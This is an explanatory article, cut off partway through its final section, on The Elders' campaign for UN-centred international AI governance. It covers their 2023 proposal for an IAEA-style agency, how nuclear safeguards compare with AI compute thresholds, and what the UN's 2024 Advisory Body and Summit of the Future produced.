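# The Elders' calls for UN-centred international governance of artificial intelligence

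## Who are The Elders, and how did AI become one of their causes?

The Elders are a group of former presidents, prime ministers and senior United Nations officials who lobby governments on war, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and, since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI). Nelson Mandela founded the group in 2007, and a London charity, The Elders Foundation, supports it. Its members mainly argue that governments should set the rules for AI together, with the UN in a leading role. They first argued this in May 2023, when they proposed an international AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear material. In 2024 they backed the UN's more modest plans, and in 2025 and 2026 they broadened their demands.

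The businessman Richard Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel came up with the idea for the group. According to The Elders' *Advisory Council*, a page about the group's supporters, they had in mind the role of elders as advisers in traditional societies, and they took the idea to Mandela. Branson's foundation, Virgin Unite, helped set up the group. Mandela announced it on 18 July 2007, his 89th birthday, according to Virgin Unite's *The Elders*.

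### Members and their UN careers

Most members join late in life, so turnover is high. *I was given a masterclass by the world's most secretive peacemakers* (2025), a profile of the group, reports that 22 people from 22 countries had served by August 2025. Only three of Mandela's 12 original members, Graça Machel, Mary Robinson and Gro Harlem Brundtland, were still active.

The group had 11 members when it turned to AI in May 2023, all listed in Kwon's Korea Times report from Seoul, *The Elders stress intergenerational collaboration in addressing global challenges*. Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired the group. Five other members were Ban Ki-moon, the former UN Secretary-General; Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway; Machel, a Mozambican politician; Hina Jilani, a leader of Pakistan's women's movement; and Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a former UN High Commissioner for Human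 Rights. The remaining five were former presidents: Elbegdorj Tsakhia of Mongolia, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, Ricardo Lagos of Chile, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico.

Lagos retired in February 2024, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon and Nobel peace laureate, joined the next month. When The Elders (2024) published a statement on AI that October, they had 12 members, including Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Santos, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for negotiating an end to Colombia's long civil war, replaced Robinson as chair on 1 November 2024. Robinson remained a member. Ban stepped down in June 2025, which brought the membership back to 11, as listed in the annual review for 2025, *Learning from History, Leading for the Future* (The Elders, 2026).

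Several members besides Ban have held senior UN posts. Kofi Annan, his predecessor as Secretary-General, was a founding member of The Elders and chaired the group from 2013 until his death in 2018. The Elders' *Global cooperation in a fragmented world*, a policy paper of September 2025, lists many of the members' other posts. Robinson and Zeid both served as High Commissioner for Human Rights, Brundtland was Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), and Clark ran the UN Development Programme (UNDP) for eight years. Zeid also had a central part in creating the International Criminal Court and was the first president of its governing body. The paper also lists Brundtland and Zedillo as members of an international commission on nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament, so both had worked on nuclear issues before The Elders drew the nuclear comparison in their AI proposal.

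### How the group works

The Elders have no formal power and cannot propose resolutions, vote on them or sign treaties. No government or UN body appoints them; the members are the charity's trustees and choose new members themselves. They rely on private meetings with leaders, public statements, and partnerships with campaign groups, think tanks and universities. On AI, they offer what their programme's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls a "moral voice", drawing on experience of how governments have handled other complex problems.

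The Elders is a small organisation by the standards of international lobbying, but it has unusually good access. In 2024, according to its annual review, *Long-View Leadership for Long-Term Threats*, members visited ten countries and met 11 heads of state or government, including the presidents of France, Brazil and Iran. Three members addressed the UN Security Council. The charity spent £3.9 million that year and had about 20 staff. Members are unpaid, but their travel cost just over £504,000.

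It is harder to judge how much this access achieves, because most of the evidence comes from the group itself. In the clearest case in the 2024 review, a minor one, members urged Brazil's finance minister in May to invite a climate scientist to address the finance ministers of the G20 group of large economies, and in July he did. The group's larger claims are less precise. For example, The Elders write that their calls for limits on arms transfers to Israel "helped to increase the political pressure" on supplier governments, which may be true, but many others were calling for the same limits. Access also doesn't always produce results. Robinson and Santos met Iran's new president in September 2024 to argue for nuclear restraint, and the group kept lobbying privately for a deal between Iran and the United States, but the United States and Israel bombed Iran in June 2025.

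In the review for 2025, the charity's chief executive, Alistair Fernie, said he saw truth in two remarks he had often heard that year: that moral authority does not work on leaders who have no respect for it, and that the world needs the group's moral voice more than ever.

### From a side subject to a programme

In 2022 the group's board approved a strategy for 2023 to 2027. It covers three "existential threats", meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or do it irreparable harm: the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Conflict, the group's oldest subject, is a fourth programme. AI was not among these priorities, but the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which helped to pay for the strategy work, says the strategy also considers AI, both as a potential threat and as a solution.

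AI became one of The Elders' causes at their board meeting in Seoul in May 2023. In *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*, a newsletter to supporters, Zedillo explained that uncontrolled AI had become steadily more prominent as "an additional existential threat" since the previous meeting in October 2022. ChatGPT had appeared between the two meetings. The members discussed what AI meant for their existing programmes and, at the end of the meeting, issued a statement calling for a new global system of control modelled on nuclear institutions.

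Robinson gave two reasons for the new interest when she and Ban spoke to The Korea Times during the visit. She was struck that the heads of large AI companies were warning of a technology they did not fully understand. She also feared for the group's older causes, saying AI would "supercharge" misinformation and undermine elections, and so weaken the world's capacity to deal with climate change. The second reason is more distinctive because it presents AI as a threat to the political cooperation that all the group's other aims depend on, and does not rely on the belief that an AI system might one day escape human control.

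In Seoul, Zedillo promised only that the group would monitor AI developments and respond across its existing work, which did not amount to an AI programme. In 2024 the group covered AI in a one-year project on existential threats, alongside climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It used the project to promote "long-view leadership", its name for decisions that weigh long-term risks and future generations as well as the next election. The project included an open letter with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and an opinion poll of 10,000 people in five countries. After the project ended, the group moved some of the work into its four programmes. In 2025 it addressed AI mainly in connection with other issues, as when Clark signed a statement on the risk that AI could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen.

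In July 2025, four members of The Elders met outside experts in Morocco to ask whether the group's strategy still suited a changed world. They thought it did, with adjustments, and in October the board made AI a full programme, the group's fifth. Fernie called this the biggest decision of the review. The board left the programme's objectives to its first meeting of 2026, and by August 2026 the website had a page setting out three priorities. That year the group also published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a joint appeal with AI experts and Nobel laureates. In July 2026, Santos and Mukwege signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons at the Vatican. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) contains the text.

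### Who pays for the AI work

Four foundations have funded work that includes AI, but only one of the grants is specifically for AI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's announcement of its 2025 grants, *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, lists $200,000 to The Elders Foundation for "strategic foresight and wisdom on the future of AI and multilateralism" (multilateralism means cooperation among many states through shared institutions). The McGovern Foundation has its own stake in UN policy. Its president, Vilas Dhar, sat on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that the UN Secretary-General appointed in October 2023.

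The other three grants supported the 2024 project or the campaign that led up to it:

| Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $294,160 (amount recommended) | The long-view leadership project |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $258,871 | Events and publicity on four threats, AI among them, March 2024 to March 2025 |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | A campaign and 2024 symposium on existential threats |

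The amounts, which total about $703,000, come from Future of Life Institute's *The Elders* (2025), Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Leadership on Existential Threats* and Packard Foundation's *The Elders Foundation*. In the charity's 2024 accounts, the existential-threats project cost £1.1 million, more than any of the four regular programmes. About half of that came from donations earmarked for the project. No figure exists for the part spent on AI.

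The 2025 accounts show no income earmarked for AI, only £55,000 for climate and £98,000 for nuclear weapons. The charity may not yet have counted the McGovern money as income. At the end of 2025 it held £148,869 for work in later years, which is close to the sterling value of $200,000, although the accounts do not identify the donor.

The available dates give little support to the idea that donors started The Elders' interest in AI. The Seoul statement came ten months before the Templeton grant started and well before the 2024 project that the Future of Life Institute supported. The institute is the obvious candidate for donor influence, since it co-published the open letter and its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, gave the keynote at the project's main event in New York. Money probably did help The Elders speak more prominently about AI once they had decided to, since the project was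 larger than anything else they ran that year.

### How the UN can act on a technology

A call for the UN to govern AI can mean several different things. The UN has no general power to regulate a technology. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but only to deal with threats to peace, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto them. The UN has four other main tools.

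A resolution of the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, is the quickest option. Most resolutions are recommendations, which show what the majority wants but don't legally bind states. But the Assembly can decide matters within the UN itself, such as setting its budget or creating a new body.

A treaty creates legal duties only for the states that join it. Negotiations can take years, and the states whose conduct matters most may stay out. Members of The Elders know this problem well from the International Criminal Court. The Elders point out that 125 states have joined the court's founding treaty, but the world's five most populous countries have not.

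An **agency** is a standing organisation with staff and a budget. A specialised agency in the strict sense, such as the WHO, has its own founding treaty and member states, and an agreement links it to the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects states to check that they do not divert material to weapons, has much the same structure, though lawyers class it as a related organisation. Unlike a resolution, an agency can work continuously and build up expertise. It has only the powers its member states have agreed to, and members can leave, as the United States did with the WHO.

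An **expert panel** assesses evidence but makes no rules, so governments find it the easiest option to accept. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. AI4D (2026), a research network with members on the panel, described it as the UN's first standing scientific body devoted only to AI.

The tools often work together. In October 2024 a General Assembly committee voted 144 to 3 for a new scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, a proposal Ban had publicly supported. Britain and France, both nuclear powers, voted against but could not stop the panel, which cannot oblige them to do anything.

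Former UN officials understandably favour institutions they have run and know well, but there is also an argument for working through the UN. Robinson said in Seoul that countries that are affected by AI but have no part in building it should be able to share in its benefits. The UN is one of the few places where such countries are entitled to a seat. A group of rich states or a set of company promises would leave most of them out. The Elders also argue that the system built since 1945, for all its faults, has brought more peace, prosperity and respect for human rights than what came before.

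In the same paper, The Elders acknowledge that the Security Council has repeatedly failed to stop or settle wars, which they blame mainly on the veto, and that governments reach agreements and then do not carry them out. Several members have seen this first-hand. Ban, who helped bring about the Paris Agreement on climate change, complained in Seoul that rich countries had still not fully delivered the $100 billion they had promised to developing countries 14 years earlier. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf led an independent panel on pandemics from 2020, with Zedillo as a member. Five years later, The Elders were still campaigning for world leaders to follow such panels' advice. The WHO's members failed to agree on a pandemic treaty in 2024 and adopted one in May 2025, but left for later a disputed annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them.

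The Elders' remedy is for willing states to go ahead and let the rest join later. Their favourite precedent is the enlargement of the Security Council from 11 members to 15 in 1965. Only one of the five permanent members supported it in the General Assembly, yet the others gave way and the change took effect within two years. This approach is harder to apply to AI because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and a treaty that either country stayed out of would not cover many of the most capable systems.

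## What did The Elders propose in 2023, and how far does the nuclear model fit AI?

The Elders published their proposal at the end of the Seoul meeting, in a statement about a page long. They wanted a new global system for managing AI, modelled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspection. They wrote the statement quickly. It cites a one-sentence warning that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had released only on 30 May, as the meeting was ending. In that warning, heads of leading AI companies ranked the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

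According to the statement, AI is progressing so fast that, without global regulation, it "poses an existential threat to humanity". The members' examples of catastrophe are an accidental nuclear launch and an engineered pandemic, both extensions of dangers they already worked on. They also fear misuse by terrorists and governments, and damage to democracy, human rights and equal treatment. They never describe an AI system escaping human control, the danger that most worried many of the researchers who signed the center's warning. By "uncontrolled AI" they seem to mean AI that no government regulates.

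The Elders reject self-regulation because the possible consequences are too severe, and because company heads were admitting that nobody fully understood what they were building. They also reject the "permissive regulatory model" of the internet, under which governments mostly let companies launch products first and wrote rules later. These are good reasons for outside checks, but national regulators could in principle provide those checks. The case for an international body also depends on the claim that uncoordinated national responses would not be enough, which The Elders assert without argument.

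The statement also says that poorer countries must share in AI's benefits, and that no existing international agency has "the mandate and expertise" for all these tasks. The latter claim was fair in 2023. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, and the International Telecommunication Union worked on technical standards, but neither could inspect an AI developer.

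### From a request to a treaty

The Elders encouraged "a country or group of countries" to ask, through the General Assembly, for the International Law Commission (ILC) to draft a treaty creating an international AI safety agency. The ILC is a body of 34 legal experts whom the Assembly elects to draft and codify international law. The statement covers only the opening moves. Under normal UN practice, the whole route would look like this:

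1. One or more governments propose a resolution asking the ILC for a draft, and the General Assembly votes for it.
2. The ILC appoints a member to lead the work, debates that member's reports and adopts a first draft. Governments comment, often for more than a year, and the ILC then revises the text.
3. The Assembly decides what to do with the draft. If it wants a treaty, states negotiate the final wording, usually at a special conference.
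4. Governments sign the treaty and ratify it under their own laws. It takes effect once enough of them have done so.

A government could also skip the Assembly vote. Under article 17 of the United Nations' *Statute of the International Law Commission*, any member state may submit a draft treaty to the Commission, though the Commission can decline to study it.

No state appears to have taken either route. The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) lists nine topics that the ILC worked on that year, including piracy and the immunity of state officials. None of them was about AI, and neither were the topics it added for later years.

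Even with a request, the ILC might have been slow. It took up the immunity of officials in 2007 and finished its draft in 2026, when it recommended that states turn the draft into a treaty "at the appropriate time". The UN's cash crisis also cut the ILC's 2025 session from twelve weeks to five, as one of its members recounts in *The International Law Commission's Seventy-Sixth (2025) Session* (2026).

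The Elders give no reason for choosing the ILC. The International Criminal Court may have been their precedent, since the ILC prepared an early draft of the court's founding treaty and Zeid later helped to create the court. That precedent is discouraging. The General Assembly first asked the ILC to study such a court in 1948, and the ILC answered in 1950 that it was desirable and possible. Committees of government representatives then wrote drafts. But according to the International Law Commission's *Question of international criminal jurisdiction*, the Assembly shelved the question in 1954 and again in 1957 because states could not agree on a definition of aggression.

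The idea of an international criminal court revived in 1989, and this time the lawyers worked quickly. Crawford's *The ILC Adopts a Statute for an International Criminal Court* traces the work from a first working group in 1992, and the International Law Commission (ILC) finished its draft in 1994. Governments agreed on a treaty in 1998, and it came into force in 2002. An AI treaty begun in mid-2023 and completed at the post-1992 pace would take effect in about 2033.

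The International Criminal Court also shows that a large majority of states can create an institution over the objections of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, but can't make them join. States adopted the court's treaty in Rome in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions, and the United States and China both announced that they had voted against it. The United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998) records that the American delegation objected to the court's jurisdiction over states that had not joined, and that the Chinese delegation insisted on state consent.

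The IAEA came about differently and much faster. President Eisenhower proposed it to the General Assembly in December 1953. Bechhoefer and Stein, who both advised the American negotiators, describe the talks in *Atoms for Peace* (1957). Eight states wrote the first draft by August 1955, while the United States dealt separately with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union then joined an enlarged group of twelve, which agreed on a text in April 1956. Most other countries joined the negotiations only at the final conference that autumn, although about half of the amendments put to a vote there passed. The agency was established in July 1957, less than four years after Eisenhower's speech. At that pace, an AI agency that The Elders proposed in May 2023 would open in January 2027.

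The members chose the IAEA as their model but recommended a route that its founders had not used. The founders' route had an obvious drawback for a group that wants poorer countries to have a say, because Burma and India complained in 1954 that Asian states had been excluded. The General Assembly has used a middle way. After a Russian proposal, it set up its own committee, open to all states, to write a treaty on cybercrime, as Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on cybercrime is established* reports. That took five years, from December 2019 to December 2024. A committee of governments looks like a better choice than a commission of lawyers for creating a new agency, because most of the difficulty lies in political bargaining.

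### How nuclear inspection works

Under the NPT, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of declarations, measurements and inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the Security Council's permanent members, promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Robinson told Kwon that the IAEA was "kind of a good model" because countries had given up one use of the atom to get another.

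Safeguards start with a state declaring its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it. Each plant keeps accounts in which the opening stock, plus arrivals, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors check these records by counting and weighing items, taking samples, and examining the agency's seals and cameras. Small discrepancies are normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks in pipes, so inspectors must judge whether a gap is too large for these causes to explain.

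Accounting of this kind can miss material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. The IAEA responded with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it.

The IAEA cannot punish a state that breaks its agreement. Its Board of Governors reports the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. The Board reported North Korea in February 2003, but the Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, the year North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

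To plan inspections, the IAEA defines how much missing material would matter. This "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is set at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium in oxide form, receives 30 kg and ships 22 kg. It should have 108 kg left. If inspectors can find only 100 kg, the missing 8 kg is one significant quantity. They would also have little time, since the IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn the oxide into bomb components in one to three weeks.

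The nearest equivalent in AI law is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models sets its threshold at 10^26.

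An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If each chip achieves 40% of that, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the European threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about three days.

Both thresholds are numbers an inspector could in principle check, but the nuclear one is more stable. The IAEA's figures for uranium have not changed since 1980, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, because the physics of a bomb hasn't changed. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so an AI agency would have to keep revising its threshold.

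### How well does the comparison hold?

Experts on nuclear policy objected quickly, and by the end of June 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the London think tank Chatham House had both published articles against the nuclear model. Nabil, an analyst at a Washington think tank, drew on these articles in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* (2023), a paper for the UN's technology envoy. Nabil argued that nuclear technology depends on scarce materials and secret knowledge, while AI depends mainly on data, algorithms and skills that are much easier to obtain.

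Anyone who has a finished model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, can copy them, unlike plutonium. But the most capable models need many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors can find and count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways for states to check on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. However, some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

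Inspection would therefore work best on new, large training runs. It could do little about models whose weights are already public, or about smaller models that become dangerous as methods improve. Inspection would still be worthwhile, because new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the largest models, but it would achieve much less than the IAEA can with plutonium.

Nabil also pointed out that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments dominate the nuclear field. This difference matters less than it seems, because the IAEA also inspects privately owned plants. The state that signs the agreement is responsible for everything on its territory. A government that joined an AI treaty would likewise have to require its companies to admit inspectors. Secrecy is a harder problem, because an inspector who can examine a training run might also learn how to repeat it.

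Nabil also argues that AI has too many uses for one agency. Autonomous weapons, police surveillance and poor countries' lack of computing power require different rules and expertise. An agency could avoid this problem by covering only the safety of the most advanced models. However, The Elders listed nuclear launches, pandemics, democracy, human rights and development together, and did not say which the agency would handle.

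Nabil gave most weight to disagreement about the danger itself. The United States, Russia and China broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, but experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. In a later version for the Yale Journal of International Affairs, Nabil added that even the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which was non-binding, drew five votes against, including India's and Russia's, while China abstained. The Elders argue that governments should act as a precaution rather than wait for certainty, because the possible harm is so great. That argument justifies preparing an agency, but it doesn't establish what inspectors should look for.

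The most serious difficulty is that an AI agency would need the great powers' consent. The IAEA's history offers some hope, since Washington and Moscow agreed on its Statute during the Cold War, but they were mainly agreeing on rules for other countries. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only under voluntary agreements, and that the IAEA draws its conclusions about selected facilities in those countries. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers themselves, so a closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites.

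The same history makes the NPT an awkward model of fairness. It lets five states keep their nuclear weapons while forbidding the rest to acquire any, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The Elders are aware of this, and Zedillo reported that at the same Seoul meeting they urged the nuclear powers to live up "at last" to their duties under the treaty. A similar treaty for AI could lock in the American and Chinese lead in return for promises that poorer countries could not enforce. Negotiators could instead apply the same limits to everyone and write the sharing of benefits into the treaty, but the leading countries would then have less reason to sign.

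### Other proposals of 2023

OpenAI's leaders had suggested a similar agency with a narrower remit eight days before the Center for AI Safety's warning. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted an international authority to inspect and audit projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and to let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Their version avoids much of the objection about AI's varied uses, but it came from a company that would be subject to the rules and had an interest in shaping them.

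Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, favoured a body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to Nabil. Such a centre would bring researchers together but have no authority over anyone else's work. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named several possible models in remarks that appear in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (which sets standards for air travel) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (which assesses evidence). He left the choice to the Advisory Body, which decided in 2024 not to recommend an agency.

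In November 2023, 22 former foreign ministers, including Hillary Clinton, joined the call for an international agency. The Aspen Ministers Forum (2023) added details that The Elders had left out: a separate organisation for safety research, "red lines" that AI systems must not cross, and a requirement that developers prove to regulators that their systems would not cross them.

Nabil did not want any of these to be a single global regulator. He wanted existing UN bodies to deal with AI in their own fields, mainly through voluntary standards and advice to developing countries. In September he named arms control as a field where the UN had an advantage, but in the later version he named technical standards and ethics instead, and advised the UN to concentrate on civilian uses. He accepted that new institutions might become necessary in the long run. His plan is much easier to carry out, but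 it would give nobody the power to inspect the most advanced models, which is the gap The Elders wanted to fill.

The Elders left most of the agency's design to others. The statement does not say whether the agency could stop a dangerous training run or only report it, which models it would cover, or who would pay for it. They later spoke more loosely of a "global norm-setting body".

Voting would be especially hard to settle. The IAEA's founders gave most of the power to a board that guaranteed a large role to states with nuclear materials, and let the full membership control the budget. A similar board for AI might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would repeat the inequality that many countries resent in the NPT. If each state had one vote, countries that build no advanced AI could outvote the two that build most of it. The Elders also do not say whether inspectors would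 have access to military systems, although an accidental nuclear launch is the first catastrophe they name.

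## What did The Elders want from the UN's 2024 decisions on AI, and what did they get?

In early 2024 two UN processes could have taken up The Elders' proposal for an international AI safety agency. The Advisory Body was working out how the world should govern AI, and diplomats were preparing the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York that September. The Elders tried to influence both. They wanted a new safety body and binding rules but got a scientific panel, a discussion forum and a non-binding agreement. In October they welcomed this outcome and did not mention the agency.

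### The open letter and Robinson's statement

The Elders and the Future of Life Institute (2024) released their open letter on 15 February and aimed it at the leaders who would attend the Summit. The letter gives five principles of long-view leadership, then lists tasks that governments could start at once. Most of the tasks are fairly specific, such as concluding a pandemic treaty and restarting talks on nuclear arms control. On AI, the signatories ask governments only to "start to build the global governance needed". They are also less sure of the danger than The Elders were in 2023, writing that nobody yet knows how significant the emerging risks will be.

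The letter's vague wording probably helped it attract a broad range of signatories. More than 150 people from nearly 60 countries signed at the launch, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, also signed, but the letter contains no comparison with that agency. The Elders later reported nearly 4,000 signatures, although the count beside The Elders and the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* is 2,672. Both figures are far below the 31,810 signatures on the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

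Robinson was much more specific a few months later. In a statement that The Elders published, she renewed the May 2023 call for "an international AI safety body" and said she looked forward to "bold and ambitious recommendations" from the Advisory Body "in the coming weeks". The statement is undated, but she must have written it between the Seoul AI summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, which she describes as recent, and the Advisory Body's report of 19 September. July or August is most likely, because the Advisory Body's deadline was 31 August.

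The Seoul meeting was the second in a series of AI safety summits that Britain started in 2023. Robinson welcomed the cooperation between the United States and China there, but objected that the commitments were still voluntary. She wanted "binding, globally agreed regulations" because private companies were making most of the decisions and governments lacked the expertise to keep up.

Her request to the Advisory Body was reasonable, because the body's terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timing of a new international agency for AI. Guterres had also said in 2023 that he would react favourably to such an agency (Lederer, 2024, *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*).

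### Why the Advisory Body did not recommend an agency

Guterres chose the Advisory Body's 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from 33 countries and included officials, academics, campaigners and company executives, all serving as individuals. James Manyika of Google was one of the two chairs. The terms of reference required members to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which did little to encourage them to propose an agency with power over companies.

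Even so, the interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), came fairly close to what The Elders wanted. In it, the members set out seven functions that international governance should perform:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading.
2. Make different countries' rules compatible.
3. Harmonise technical standards and safety frameworks.
4. Help people to use AI for economic and social benefit.
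5. Share talent, computing power and data.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Hold states and companies to agreed norms.

The members wrote that they could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and global enforcement. They estimated it would take 36 months to set up enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity with "off-switches". An agency like the IAEA would do much of this work, though the members left open whether there should be one institution or several.

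The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, concentrates on the softer functions. Its seven recommendations are a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a fund to help poorer countries, a common framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

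The members did not recommend an agency because, they said, nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and governments had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". They also limited themselves to what the UN could achieve within a year. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy and a member of the group, told reporters that an agency was unnecessary for now, but that the group had not ruled out needing one later.

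On the merits, the members mostly repeated critics' 2023 objections to the nuclear comparison. They added that AI-based weapons will not be expensive to build or difficult to hide. They did not consider inspecting only the largest training runs in that discussion.

They did name three developments that might justify an agency later: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain; the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state; and evidence of "superintelligence", which they said no existing system showed.

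But the members also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, which is hard to reconcile with their decision. If governments began negotiating an agency only when AI systems were becoming uncontrollable, it would probably arrive years too late, even if they moved as fast as the IAEA's founders. In the meantime, the members proposed that the panel study whether the world needed an agency and that governments share information about serious incidents. That might give governments earlier warning, but it would not speed up treaty negotiations.

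### Contacts between The Elders and the Advisory Body

The documented engagement between The Elders and the UN AI Advisory Body consists of public statements and a few personal links. There is no public record of a meeting or a formal submission. The Advisory Body lists dozens of consultations between January and May 2024 and does not name The Elders in any of them. The Elders' review of 2024 describes many of their members' meetings, but none with the Advisory Body. The Elders may still have been among the more than 150 organisations that sent written submissions.

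Robinson, Santos, Clark and Zedillo met Guterres privately in New York that September, but the Advisory Body had already published its final report, so they could not have changed it.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, is the only known personal link between The Elders and the Advisory Body during its working year. He signed the open letter while he was a member. Vilas Dhar was also a member, but his foundation's grant to The Elders dates from 2025. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy and another former member, appears beside Santos in Citizen Digital's *Former presidents, Nobel Laureate and global AI experts urge governments to act*, a report on the joint appeal of March 2026. Some of Thigo's former colleagues signed that appeal. These later links came too late to explain what the Advisory Body recommended. More likely, its work brought together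 experts who favoured a role for the UN, and The Elders turned to some of them afterwards.

### The September visit and the poll

The September visit to New York was the largest The Elders had ever made. Fernie counts nine members in his foreword to the annual review, though a later page gives eight. On 20 September, the day after the Advisory Body reported, they held a public event for about 200 guests and launched The Elders' *Intergenerational Call to Action* (2024). All 12 members wrote it with eight younger experts and activists, including Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute.

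The authors want regulation based on principles, and they want AI used against problems such as climate change and poverty, not simply to raise company profits. They also want every state to have the means to build its own AI tools. They do not mention an agency, a treaty or the Advisory Body. The omission was probably not a reaction to the Advisory Body's decision, since they must have written most of the text before 19 September. With 20 authors and four threats to cover, they had little room for institutional detail.

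The appeal cites a supporting opinion poll, which The Elders' *Existential threats* summarises. Portland, a London communications firm, surveyed 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. (The five national samples add up to 10,452, and The Elders do not explain the difference.) Sixty per cent saw AI as a significant threat and 65% supported more international governance of it. About four in five worried about job losses and about cyberattacks that use AI, while 29% said they knew little or nothing about AI's risks.

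In The Elders' summary of the poll, 65% of respondents support "increased" international governance, but in the Call to Action they support "strong" international governance. The summary does not include the questions, so readers cannot tell which word is closer to what people were asked. The Call to Action also refers to "people around the globe", although the poll did not cover China or any European country. Each country supplied about 2,000 answers, so unless Portland adjusted for population, South Africa counted as much as India, which has more than 20 times as many people.

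With samples of that size, random error within each country is about two percentage points. The main weakness is that "international governance" can mean almost anything, and respondents can support it without giving anything up. The result suggests that leaders in these five countries need not fear voters if they cooperate on AI. It does not show that people want the UN to lead, would accept foreign inspectors, or would support limits on their own country's companies. Support for a pandemic treaty, a more definite proposal, was higher, at 77%.

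### What governments agreed at the Summit

Governments adopted the Compact without a vote on 22 September, as an annex to the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). Russia, Iran and several others had proposed a late amendment against interference in matters of national sovereignty, which would also have reduced the role of companies and campaign groups, the United Nations (2024) reported. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. China abstained, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, but afterwards welcomed the Compact and described the UN as the main channel for digital governance.

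The International Telecommunication Union's page *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the nine paragraphs on AI, in which governments made two firm decisions. They agreed to establish the Scientific Panel, with members from all regions, and to start the Global Dialogue, which would meet alongside existing UN conferences. They left the details to later negotiations, which ended in August 2025 with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

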